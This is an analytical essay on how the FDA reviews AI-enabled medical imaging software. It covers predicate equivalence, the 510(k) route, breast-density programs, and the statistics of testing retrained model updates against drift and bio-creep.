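The petition also relied on the third factor for exemption, claiming that radiologists can readily detect changes that affect safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that for an individual patient nobody may know the true answer until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. If a program flags a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy. RSNA called such failures "silent" because the software gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

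Monitoring is the petitioners' best reply. One radiologist can't judge the software from one patient, but a company can compare thousands of results with later biopsies, using real patients instead of a test set. The FDA was not convinced. The petition let each company decide what monitoring was proportionate to the risk, and Carey reports that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate the individual plans.

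Monitoring is also slow. For the mammogram program, the company would need to know the outcome for a little over 300 women with cancer to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 90 to 85 percent. That means more than 60,000 mammograms. The software might process that many in a few weeks, but a missed cancer can take a year or more to come to light, and in a year the worse version would miss 250 more cancers than the old one. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) rejects routine testing as a safeguard because too many patients could be harmed first.

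Hospitals would have to do much of the checking, and they receive no dedicated payment for it. The American College of Radiology warned that small practices would end up trusting the manufacturer. They would also have less information, because without a 510(k) filing there would be no published 510(k) summary.

### The comments and the alternatives

The FDA received nearly 50 comments, and Carey reports that most opposed the petition. Innolitics (2026) analysed 20 of them and found six in favour, six against and eight in favour with conditions, so the opposition may have been softer than Carey's report suggests. Innolitics counts the American College of Radiology among the opponents, although much of the college's letter explains how to make an exemption safer.

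Companies disagreed about the exemption. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that RevealDx, which had just had a product cleared and might have qualified for the exemption itself, called some such exemptions potentially "dangerous to the public". The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, argued that the current system filters out poor algorithms.

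The FDA suggested that companies use PCCPs to achieve some of what the petition wanted. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its main problem, and it seems to be right, because it wants to add new findings and a plan generally doesn't allow that. RSNA would rather make the plans mandatory and let radiologists report problems with the software directly to the FDA.

A more promising compromise is to keep the review but ask for different evidence. Harrison.ai endorses a proposal, made in one comment, to replace most reader studies with tests of the software alone, which cost far less. The American College of Radiology was open to this on the condition that only doctors who can read the images unaided may use the software.

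Testing the software alone, however, does not show whether radiologists are more accurate when they use it. The National Center for Health Research cites a large study of older, widely used software for detecting cancer on mammograms. In everyday practice, radiologists were no more accurate with the software than without it, and some found fewer cancers when they used it.

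## The case that equivalence is the wrong test for trained models

Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to review fewer devices, while other critics want it to stop relying on predicates. They object that finding a device equivalent to an older one doesn't show that either works. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, notes that people were calling the 510(k) route a loophole within two years of its creation. He argues that the problem is worse for trained models, since two models can have the same design and behave quite differently.

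### As safe as what?

The Supreme Court made the best-known statement of the general criticism in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed, and she sued the company under Florida law. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred her claims. The Court let the case go ahead, partly because the FDA had only found the pacemaker equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design.

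The FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the route protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) review, with some exceptions, is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that it could not become such an evaluation while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device. A finding of equivalence shows that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, so its value depends on what people know about the predicate, and they know little about many predicates. The expert panels that sorted pre-1976 devices into classes considered types of device and their risks, not individual products.

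The committee did not think there was a public-health crisis, and it accepted that years of clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older devices. It still advised the FDA against investing further in the 510(k) route. It wanted the agency to gather the information needed to design a replacement that would cover devices both before and after sale, and it wanted Congress to enact it. The committee thought the available information was inadequate to describe the new system in detail.

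The FDA and the device industry disagreed with the committee, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and the 510(k) route remained in use. Under its 2014 guidance, the FDA still relies on its earlier judgement of the predicate, which doesn't address the committee's point about products that nobody had assessed individually.

Equivalence has academic defenders too. James Flaherty argued in the *Food and Drug Law Journal* in 2008 that the route was still valid, and the statute offers some support for that view. In 1990, years after the FDA had cleared Lohr's pacemaker, Congress added a requirement to show that a device with different technology is as safe and effective as one already on sale. This requirement largely reflected existing practice.

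Long use is a weaker defence, because doctors had used lasers on discs for nearly 30 years before a randomised trial showed how often patients needed a second operation.

### Why a model's design reveals so little

Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, starts with the word "device". Congress wrote the 1976 law with physical objects in mind. The FDA extended it to some standalone software in draft policies of 1987 and 1989, reasoning that software works with hardware. Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, had already complained to Congress that FDA staff thought of software as "some kind of new bedpan". The agency later treated trained models as a kind of software. Kim thinks each extension ignored differences that affect how a product should be tested.

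People can predict much of what a physical device will do from its design. Kim's example is a catheter that doctors thread through a vein in the arm. Its width, number of channels and flow rate help a doctor judge where else in the body it could safely go. Ordinary software is harder to assess, but an engineer can at least read the code, since a programmer wrote each part for a purpose.

A trained model is different because its function comes mostly from its training. Its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, reveals very little about what it does. Researchers have used one common architecture, the convolutional network, to recognise speech, classify neutrino collisions and read images. Different architectures can also do the same job. Developers designed diffusion models to generate images and now use some of them to write text, while transformers, which most language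 models use, can also produce images.

Looking at the parameters doesn't help much either, because in a neural network the effect of one parameter depends on many others. In a linear model, such as a risk score that adds points for age and blood pressure, each parameter has a separate effect. Kim would therefore regulate linear models like ordinary software and apply his argument only to nonlinear ones, which people can judge only by testing.

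He then applies this to the two ways of passing the equivalence test:

- **Same technology.** Kim thinks this carries no useful information about a model, because even models with identical architectures and training data can perform differently.
- **Different technology.** Kim finds it unclear how the FDA decides whether such a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, or whether it raises different questions. Since 96 percent of AI-enabled devices came through 510(k), he infers that the bar is very low.

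Kim thinks risk classes don't make up for this, because the FDA assigns them mainly by a device's purpose. The Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is in the same category as a clamp that holds a patient's head still. Similarly, a new AI program can join a category that is older than medical AI and be subject to its controls. Kim reports that the five largest categories of AI-enabled devices, which contain nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls relevant to AI.

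The argument about architecture is a convincing objection to comparing designs, but not to comparing results, for instance by running two programs on the same scans. Kim seems to accept this, since one of his proposals would keep predicates and require that comparison. How far the argument applies to the 510(k) route therefore depends on which kind of comparison the FDA makes.

### From measuring tissue to deep learning

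Kim's main example is WRDensity, a program from Whiterabbit.ai that the FDA cleared on 30 October 2020. It assesses breast density, the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue in the breast compared with fat. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Radiologists sort breasts into four categories, from A (almost all fat) to D (extremely dense). WRDensity suggests a category using deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

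Its predicates lead back to programs that measured tissue:

| Program | Cleared | Predicate | How it assesses density |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Vu Breast Density | December 2013 | Quantra and Volpara, which estimate the volume of dense tissue | Area of dense tissue as a share of the breast |
| DM-Density | February 2018 | M-Vu, by then renamed iReveal | Area |
| densityai | February 2020 | DM-Density | "Image feature-based" |
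| WRDensity | October 2020 | densityai | "Image feature-based with deep learning" |

Kim traces the chain further back, to 1991, where the FDA's records of the predicates end. Only some of the products in the chain are on the agency's AI list.

It is hard to say exactly where AI entered. Innolitics' *M-VU BREAST DENSITY* does not label M-Vu as AI. Innolitics' *DM-Density* lists M-Vu as the predicate for the next program, DM-Density. Dalhousie University's *Associate Professor Mo Abdolell's company Densitas Receives 510(k) Clearance for Breast Density* (2018) describes DM-Density as machine learning software. But the program still reported areas in square centimetres, which a radiologist could compare with the image.

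Two years later, the company made a bigger change. According to Innolitics' *densitas densityai*, it dropped the area figures from the output and reported only the category. The company used the quicker Special 510(k) and described the focus of its submission as compatibility with new mammography systems. The switch from "area-based" to "image feature-based" assessment appears in one row near the end of a long comparison table.

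The comparison table in Innolitics' *WRDensity by Whiterabbit.ai* has a similar row, where the only difference is the words "with deep learning". The patients, users, image formats and outputs in the rest of the table are nearly identical. This is an unusually clear case of predicate creep. Each step looks small, but a program that estimated the volume of dense tissue has led to one that assigns a category in a way nobody can fully explain.

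### Does a trained model raise a different question?

In draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025, the FDA (2025) said that an AI-enabled device can be substantially equivalent to a predicate without AI. The device must meet the ordinary conditions for new technology, which include having the same intended use as the predicate and raising no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

The guidance does recommend that companies also describe the model and its training data, explain how they tested it, and check how well it works for different groups of patients. Reviewers may ask for more evidence.

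The same guidance acknowledges that models can rely on correlations in the data that don't match any plausible biological mechanism. A trained model might call a breast dense because of the hospital the image came from, if that hospital had more patients with dense breasts in the training data. A program that measures the area of dense tissue can get the area wrong, but not for that reason. Kim cites a study in which models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays learned shortcuts of this kind instead of signs of disease.

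This looks a little like the embryo laser, whose heat the FDA treated as a different question. By the same reasoning, the first trained model of each kind would have to go through De Novo, and later models could cite that first one.

The FDA appears to treat shortcuts as part of the old question of how often the program is wrong. That seems reasonable if the company tests the model on images from hospitals whose data its developers never used, because most shortcuts stop working there, but much less reasonable if the test images come from the same places as the training images. The answer to the legal question therefore depends in practice on the quality of the tests.

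### How much testing the law requires

Kim overstates when he describes 510(k) as having "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise". His quotation of the statute leaves out the 1990 requirement for devices with different technology, although his summary underneath mentions "demonstrably equivalent safety". A company with new technology must submit evidence, but the law lets the FDA decide whether that evidence has to include clinical data.

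Special controls can be much more specific. The government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR, contains detailed testing requirements for several types of radiology software:

| Type of software | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of lesions that may be cancer | Readers perform better with the software; results for the software alone |
| Medical image analysers | Readers perform better with the software |
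| Triage | The software prioritises scans effectively, for example by shortening the time to review; results for the software alone |
| Detection and diagnosis combined | Readers perform better with the software; results for the software alone |

In each case the test data must include enough patients from important groups to estimate how well the software works for each group. The FDA added another type to the regulations in June 2026, based on a heart-imaging program it had authorised in 2023 (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026). This type covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans and has a plan for future updates. The company must keep its test data independent of the training data and document how it will test each planned change. Software that doesn't comply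 with the controls falls outside the type and can end up in Class III.

Kim acknowledges that "at least one" category has thorough controls, but several do. One of his examples also seems to be in the wrong category. He complains that a "Medical Image Analyzer" using deep learning is treated like one that only adjusts brightness and contrast. But the regulation for medical image analysers covers software that directs a doctor to possible abnormalities, which a brightness control doesn't do.

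His complaint fits WRDensity's own category much better. That category developed from systems for storing and viewing images, and it now ranges from basic image processing to complex automated measurements. Its only special controls are voluntary standards for image formats and test patterns.

The difference probably comes from how each category began. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* describes how the agency created a new Class II type in 2017 for AI that helps diagnose breast lesions, so that later companies could avoid premarket approval. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reports a similar change for some detection software in January 2020. When the FDA first lets a type of software into Class II, it has to write controls that justify the decision, whereas a program that joins an old category gets whatever controls are already there.

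### What the companies tested

Whiterabbit.ai tested WRDensity even though its category had no AI-specific controls. Five radiologists independently assessed 871 mammography exams, and the company compared the program's categories with their consensus. It reported a weighted kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. Each disagreement carries a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the categories, so confusing A with B costs 1, A with C costs 4 and A with D costs 9. The score is then

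kappa = 1 − (actual total penalty ÷ total penalty expected by chance).

WRDensity scored 0.90, meaning its total penalty was a tenth of what chance would have produced. It put 51 of the 871 exams, or about 6 percent, on the wrong side of the line between dense and non-dense.

WRDensity's predicate, densityai, had scored 0.87 in a test on 796 cases with four radiologists. The scores don't show that WRDensity is better, because the two tests used different images and radiologists. Neither summary reports a test of the new program and its predicate on the same images, so the FDA found these programs equivalent without a head-to-head comparison.

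A more recent case comes closer to the one that worries Kim most. In August 2025 the FDA cleared a new version of MammoScreen BD, another breast-density program, with the previous version as its predicate. The maker, Therapixel, argued that both relied on "the same fundamental scientific technology". It still ran new tests for the mammography machines it was adding:

| Machines | Patients | Kappa | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
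|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic Envision | 500 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GE | 376 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Passing required the lower end to be above 0.85, a threshold that did not depend on the previous version's score. Therapixel took the test images from sources it had not used in training.

In these files, the comparison with a predicate determined the device's class, the controls that applied to it and the kind of result that would count as evidence. For example, agreement with radiologists was enough, and nobody had to show that women's cancers were found earlier. The tests provided the evidence that the software worked. Kim is right that similarity to the predicate is weak evidence of performance, but wrong to suggest that the FDA had no other evidence.

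A fixed pass mark of 0.85 limits one danger of predicate creep, because a series of small losses can't take a program below that mark. But it also lets a new version be worse than the old one. MammoScreen BD could fall from 0.93 to 0.88 on GE images and still pass if the test was large enough. Therapixel's update plan uses the same mark for a version it will retrain for Siemens machines, and the public summary doesn't mention a side-by-side test against the current version.

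Breast density is also unusually easy to test. The category is a visual judgement by radiologists, so a good panel's consensus is about as close to the right answer as anyone can get, whereas a panel looking for cancer can be wrong. The programs are also labelled as giving doctors additional information, not a diagnosis. A handful of these files therefore can't show how carefully the FDA examines software for strokes or cancer.

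For such software the predicate may contribute even less. The FDA cleared cmTriage, which moves suspicious mammograms up a radiologist's queue, with ContaCT as its predicate. ContaCT, an AI program authorized through De Novo, looks for signs of stroke on CT scans. Both programs alert doctors to urgent images, so the comparison makes sense for deciding which rules apply. But nobody could learn how well cmTriage finds breast cancer from ContaCT's performance on strokes.

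### Strengthening the route

The least disruptive reform would be to give the old, broad categories testing requirements like those for newer types of software. This would directly address Kim's finding about the five largest categories. In 1990, Congress gave the FDA the power to impose such requirements as special controls, so the agency wouldn't need a new kind of clearance.

It would take up FDA staff time and require companies to pay for larger studies, a cost Harrison.ai already considers excessive. At present, the FDA adds new controls slowly. Innolitics counted 86 AI authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, 84 of them through 510(k). The other two were De Novo authorisations, each creating a new device type with controls that later companies will have to meet.

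The Institute of Medicine's objection still applies, because the legal standard would remain equivalence to a predicate. But the objection matters less if a company must also show directly that doctors do better with its software.

Kim would go further and amend the statute so that an AI device could cite a predicate only if it performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data that the developers had not used for training. He doesn't estimate the cost, but testing could require many patients. Suppose two programs each find 90 percent of cancers and disagree on one cancer in ten. A company would need scans from roughly 300 patients with cancer to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new program's detection rate is at most 5 percentage points lower, and about 2,000 for a margin of 2 points.

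The company would also need a working copy of the predicate, which may belong to a competitor or no longer be on sale. And a weak predicate would still be easy to match. A fixed pass mark of the kind Therapixel used avoids both problems, so it may be sensible to require a fixed mark for every device, and a side-by-side test as well whenever a company updates its own device.

Kim's second amendment would let the FDA refuse a device because of uses that the company hadn't proposed. He worries that doctors might come to treat an alert from triage software as a diagnosis, although nobody tested it for that. The concern is fair, but the power could be very broad. Triage programs have to detect signs of disease to work, so the FDA could object to almost any of them on this basis.

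### Replacing it

Kim's more radical idea is to regulate medical AI like drugs. Chemists can describe a drug's structure but can't predict everything the drug will do in the body, so companies have to test it on people. He thinks trained models need the same approach, including some testing by doctors in real clinics. The trials could be cheaper than drug trials, since companies could test many models on the same stored scans without recruiting new patients each time.

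The main objection to regulating models like drugs is that models, unlike drugs, change every few months. Kim calls a new investigational application for each version of a model "arguably the proper way" to ensure safety, but this would bring back the delays that update plans are meant to avoid, and probably make them worse. The FDA's drug centre would also have to build expertise in AI. And because every model runs inside ordinary software, the agency might have to treat each product as a combination of a drug and a device.

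Kim's last option is a new FDA centre for medical AI, which could collect test data, develop benchmarks and check models built by universities and companies. He thinks the existing centres will struggle as AI takes on more of a doctor's work. His example is RayStation, which the FDA cleared in 2025. He says it plans radiation treatment from scans and carries it out once a physician gives the command.

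A new centre would need money and specialist staff, and the FDA lost many employees to cuts in 2025. Kim is more hopeful about the politics, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for better evaluation of AI and better scientific datasets.

The centre would probably also need new powers from Congress. The FDA tried to build a separate route for software in a pilot programme that relied partly on the quality of nine selected companies. Some senators objected that the agency was exceeding its authority, and by the end of the pilot the agency had conceded that it was. If Congress created the centre without changing the definition of substantial equivalence, the new staff would still have to clear most AI by comparing it with a predicate.

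## Whether a retrained model is still the same device

Supporters of update plans think that a company can retrain a model and still be selling the device that the FDA cleared. Kim thinks that a similarity in design between two models tells a reviewer almost nothing. Part of the disagreement is about what "the same device" means. It can mean at least four things, and retraining preserves some of them much better than others:

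| Meaning of "same" | Does it survive retraining? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same intended use | Yes, unless the company changes its claims | Read the label |
| Same architecture | Usually | Read the design file |
| Same average performance | Often, but nobody can assume it | Test on enough cases |
| Same answer for each patient | Almost never | Run both versions on the same cases |

The equivalence test doesn't require a new version to give each patient the same answer as the old one.

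A retrained model keeps its intended use because the company controls the label. It usually keeps its architecture too, although Fibresolve's update added a second model. Its performance is harder to assess, because neither intended use nor architecture shows how well the new version works.

### Training the same model twice

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters a little at a time, using one batch of examples after another. The parameters often start at random values, and the computer usually shuffles the examples. Many settings fit the data about equally well, so the one that training reaches depends partly on chance.

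In *Individual predictions matter* (2019), Zech, Forde and Littman measured how much retraining changes a model's predictions. They trained a chest X-ray model 50 times on the same images, with the same settings and starting parameters, and changed only the order of the images. Each version looked for 14 findings on 22,433 test X-rays.

Overall performance barely differed among the 50 versions. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the finding a higher score than a random one without it. For pneumonia, the average AUC was 0.76, and nearly all the versions fell within a range of 0.023.

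Predictions for individual patients varied widely between versions. For a given X-ray and finding, the highest of the 50 predicted probabilities was typically about 12 times the lowest. One patient's X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia, depending on the version. On average, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart.

A hospital that installs an update replaces one version with another, so it would see a smaller change than the full range across 50 versions. If the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, two versions picked at random would differ by about a quarter of that range, or 11 percentile points, which is still enough to move some patients across a cutoff.

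*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) reports the same effect outside X-rays, in models trained repeatedly on the same health records.

Real retraining also uses new data, which can change the answers more than chance alone does. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the two effects by training several kinds of model 100 times on simulated patients. The table shows how widely the predictions varied for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 percent. Each figure is the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95 percent of predictions:

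| Model | Same 500 training patients, new random start | New set of 500 training patients | New set of 5,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple linear model) | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 14 | 49 | 15 |

Both models were right about 73 to 74 percent of the time throughout. Miller and Blume describe the effect of random starts in neural networks as comparable to the effect of new data, but with 500 patients the new data had more than three times the effect. Even the simple model, which chance didn't affect, gave quite different answers after training on different patients. Both models gave more consistent answers when trained on more data.

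A different risk score doesn't always lead to a different decision. Miller and Blume also used records of heart attack patients, where the cutoff for high risk was about 7 percent. The network's predictions varied most for the patients at greatest risk, and many of them scored above the cutoff with every version.

### Updates that help some patients and fail others

A "negative flip" is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when a model has to learn extra categories. The stroke company would run this risk if it retrained its model to detect bleeding as well as blockages.

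In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) retrained models on successive batches of data from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. Up to 7 percent of the predictions changed between one version and the next. Changes were more common for girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated households, though the gaps were mostly small. For example, 5.4 percent of children from lower-income households had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6 percent of those from higher-income households.

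The study also gives a reason to keep updating. Models retrained on all the earlier data had an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for a model that was never updated, though neither score is very good.

An update can look like an improvement even when it does much more harm to one group. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update using records of 78,475 emergency department visits. The model predicted which patients would need admission, and they assumed staff would review the 20 percent of visits with the highest scores. The update added laboratory results, which only some patients had by three hours after arrival.

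The new model identified more of the admitted patients overall. But among those without laboratory results, it identified only 4.2 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for a model retrained on the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9 and 22.6 percent. Sick patients with test results now scored higher and displaced untested patients from the list. A company that checked only overall performance would have released this update.

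Once the researchers found the problem, they addressed it by setting separate cutoffs for patients with and without laboratory results, which recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. Fibresolve's second version instead reverts to version 1 when the extra information is missing. That should work for a program that judges each patient separately, but it would be less reliable for a ranked list, where a patient can move down even if their own score stays the same.

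### Should every patient get the same answer?

There are good reasons to want consistent answers. Doctors learn where a program tends to go wrong, and an update can make that experience misleading. If a patient is scanned before and after an update, the doctor may also mistake a change in the software for a change in the disease.

But an updated version that never changes an answer can't correct the old version's mistakes. Doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a hospital study in which radiologists reading abdominal CT scans disagreed with colleagues 30 percent of the time and with their own earlier readings 25 percent of the time. In this respect, retraining a model is like replacing a radiologist with another who did equally well on the same exam, except that an update can make the replacement in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

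Requiring identical answers would therefore be too strict, but companies could report how many answers changed in each direction. In the stroke example, version 2 found 9 blockages that version 1 had missed, but it missed 12 that version 1 had found. If the numbers had been 49 and 52, the net loss would still have been 3 blockages, but the update would have affected many more patients.

Companies can also make a model's predictions more consistent by averaging those of several versions. When Zech and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten versions, the variation for individual X-rays fell by nearly 70 percent, but a hospital would need to run ten models instead of one.

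### How small losses add up

If it is unreasonable to require identical answers from a retrained model, the case for calling it the same device depends on its average performance. Companies usually test this with a non-inferiority margin, and the result depends heavily on which version they compare it with.

Suppose a program's sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is 92 percent, and each update may lower it by up to 2 percentage points from the previous version. After six updates, sensitivity could be as low as 80 percent even though every version passed its test. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, the program would then miss 200 instead of 80. If the company compares each version with the original, sensitivity can't fall below 90 percent, however many updates there are.

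The original is a weaker reference once the program has improved. Suppose version 3 finds 96 percent of cases. The lowest permitted sensitivity for the next four versions depends on what the company compares them with:

| Reference | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version only | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Original only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 94% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
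| Every earlier version | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Using both comparisons, as the FDA recommends, prevents a sudden drop in performance and sets a minimum level, but the model can still lose all of its improvement through a series of small declines. Only comparing each new version with every earlier one prevents this.

### When patients or scanners change

A fixed reference works only if the test still resembles the patients whom the program sees. Suppose the original version finds 92 percent of cases on the company's stored scans. Hospitals have since bought new scanners and now treat older patients, and on today's scans the same version finds only 84 percent. Three things can go wrong with a 2-point margin:

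- The company tests a new version on the stored scans. It finds 91 percent and passes, but the result says little about how the program performs today.
- The company tests both versions on today's scans. The new one finds 82.5 percent and passes, because the original has become worse too.
- The company retrains the model for today's patients. The new version finds 90 percent of cases on today's scans but only 89 percent on the stored ones, so it fails and hospitals keep the worse version.

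The company can avoid the first two problems by using recent scans and setting a minimum score that doesn't depend on any earlier version, like the 85 percent mark in the stroke company's plan. The third is harder because, if some hospitals still have the old scanners, the loss on stored scans is real and someone has to decide whether the gain elsewhere justifies it.

### Passing by luck

So far the arithmetic has treated each test result as exact. In practice a company tests a sample of patients, and a version that should fail will sometimes pass. Statisticians often set the chance of this at 5 percent. If a company proposes 12 updates that should all fail, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

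1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46 percent.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent among the 12 tests, so that each bad update has about a 0.4 percent chance of passing. To keep the same chance of passing a good update, the company would then need about twice as many cases for each test.

Small apparent improvements in a model are often not real. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the common practice of trying several changes and accepting the best one if it scores higher than the current model. On new data, between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates performed the same as the old model or worse. That share was between 38 and 64 percent when the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4 percent when the gain was above 2 points.

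This happens because the candidate that scores best among several owes its score partly to luck. Sunaryono proposes choosing the update on one part of the data, testing it on another, and accepting it only if the gain is clearly larger than a set minimum. With this method, at most 1.7 percent of accepted updates were false improvements. The method also rejects some small but real improvements, which therefore never reach patients.

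### How many cases a test needs

A 2-point margin sounds modest but takes a lot of patients to test. Suppose both versions really find 92 percent of cases and the company tests them on separate groups of patients. It accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a version that has lost the full 2 points, and wants an 80 percent chance of passing one that has lost nothing. Each version then needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,300 patients with the disease.

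The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent and 80 percent chances. If one woman in 200 has cancer, a sample with 2,300 cancers requires about 460,000 mammograms, although a company can save effort by collecting known cancers from hospital archives.

Running both versions on the same scans is much cheaper. Scans on which they agree can't show that one is better, so only the disagreements matter. If *d* is the share of diseased patients on whom the versions disagree, the company needs about

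(1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* ÷ 0.02² patients.

In the stroke example, the two versions differed on 21 of 500 blockages, or 4.2 percent. At that rate, about 650 patients would be enough, with both versions tested on the same patients. The estimate of about 2,000 for Kim's proposal was based on more disagreement and a stricter error rate. Specialists could also save time by concentrating on the scans where the versions differ.

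The reduction in sample size depends on how similar the versions are. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on nearly 15 percent of cases, and the company would again need about 2,300 patients. So although the law doesn't require an updated version to give each patient the same answer, a company whose updates change few answers can prove average performance with far fewer patients.

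A larger test doesn't prevent drift, however. With 2,300 patients per version, an update whose true sensitivity has fallen by 1 point passes only about a third of the time. With 23,000 it usually passes, because the test is precise enough to show that the loss is less than 2 points. Six such updates would bring sensitivity down to 86 percent if the company always compares with the previous version, so preventing drift requires a better reference.

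### Using the same test set again

Collecting even 650 cases for every update is expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to reuse their test set. Reuse creates a risk that developers will gradually learn what passes, even if they never see the scans.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly reusing test data can mislead. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. In their simulation, a developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse. The developer proposes 50 changes and tests each on the same 100 patients, learning only whether it passed. When a change passes, the developer goes further in the same direction.

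With no correction for reusing the test data, the developer got at least one inferior version approved 75 percent of the time. By the end, the tests showed an apparent rise in AUC of at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test, and the test set had only 100 patients, so an honest company with a larger test set should do better. But people who only want their update to pass can unintentionally do something similar.

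Corrections exist, but simple ones make each test very strict. Each proposed update can depend on which earlier ones passed, so a series of 15 tests has 32,767 possible hypotheses, and dividing the permitted error among all of them leaves very little for each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues developed methods that pass on the unused share of the error when an update succeeds and account for how similar the versions are.

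In a second simulation, a developer made mostly good updates and tested them on reused data from 800 patients. An average of two updates passed under the simple correction and 5.5 under the best method, which gave a final model with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The best method requires the developer to state in advance exactly how it would retrain the model. A PCCP must already include something close to this, so a company with a detailed plan could reuse its test data more safely than one that decides on each update as it goes.

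### The bio-creep simulations

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the drift that occurs when each new treatment only has to be "no worse" than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested whether the same thing could happen with medical AI. They wrote the paper after the FDA proposed letting companies make agreed updates but before it said how to test them.

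They compared six policies. In most of them, a new version had to be better than its reference on sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The table gives the final sensitivity in three of their simulations:

| Policy | Which versions it accepts | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall | Retraining on more and more data |
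|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | All of them | No better than guessing | 71% | 96% |
| Reset | Those that pass against the latest approved version | 72% | 80% | 96% |
| Baseline | Those that pass against the original | 78% | 75% | 96% |
| BAC | Those that pass against every approved version, with a limit on expected errors | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements allow more room for error | 78% | 80% | 95% |
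| Fixed | None | 79% | 70% | 57% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Reset approved about nine of these updates, and sensitivity fell from 79 to 72 percent, with specificity falling by almost as much. Baseline avoided this drift but did badly in the second simulation. Once the program had improved, almost any version could beat the original, so Baseline kept approving versions that were worse than the one already in use.

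BAC and BABR did well in both, but they were slower to deliver improvements. When the developer just retrained on more data, every policy that allowed updates eventually reached about the same sensitivity, but Blind got there sooner. Its sensitivity averaged 92 percent over the whole period, compared with 84 percent for Reset and a little under 83 percent for BAC. Patients would have had a worse program while the developer gathered the evidence that the stricter policies required. Never updating was much worse than any of these policies.

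These simulations show that bio-creep can happen, but they don't measure how often it would. The first was designed to cause it, with 200 rounds of proposals from a developer whose work kept getting worse. The third looks more like a company that retrains on more and better data, and there the choice of policy made little difference to the final result.

The stricter policies struggled most when the population changed. In the harshest test, the ranking of the models kept changing, so a bad version could look better for a while. The BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, while keeping the original model would have given 77 percent. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggested that experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

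In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) tried to deal directly with changes in the patient population, using an approval policy that learns from monitoring data. The policy approves updates quickly while performance is stable and more cautiously when it isn't. The program can also withhold an answer, which leaves the decision to the doctor. If the patient population changes gradually enough, the method limits the average harm, counting each withheld answer as a fixed amount of harm.

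But the method needs correct answers for a sample of patients in every period, and for cancer those may take years. The program may also combine several versions and change how much weight it gives each one. It would be hard for the FDA to agree to such changes in advance, or for a hospital to know what it was using.

### Which policy a PCCP resembles

A PCCP that follows the FDA's recommendation combines Baseline and Reset. It is closer to Baseline in the most important respect, because the original sets a fixed minimum standard. BAC also protects every improvement and limits the chance of error over a whole series of updates, which the two comparisons alone don't do. A company could add both protections to its plan, but it would need larger tests or slower updates.

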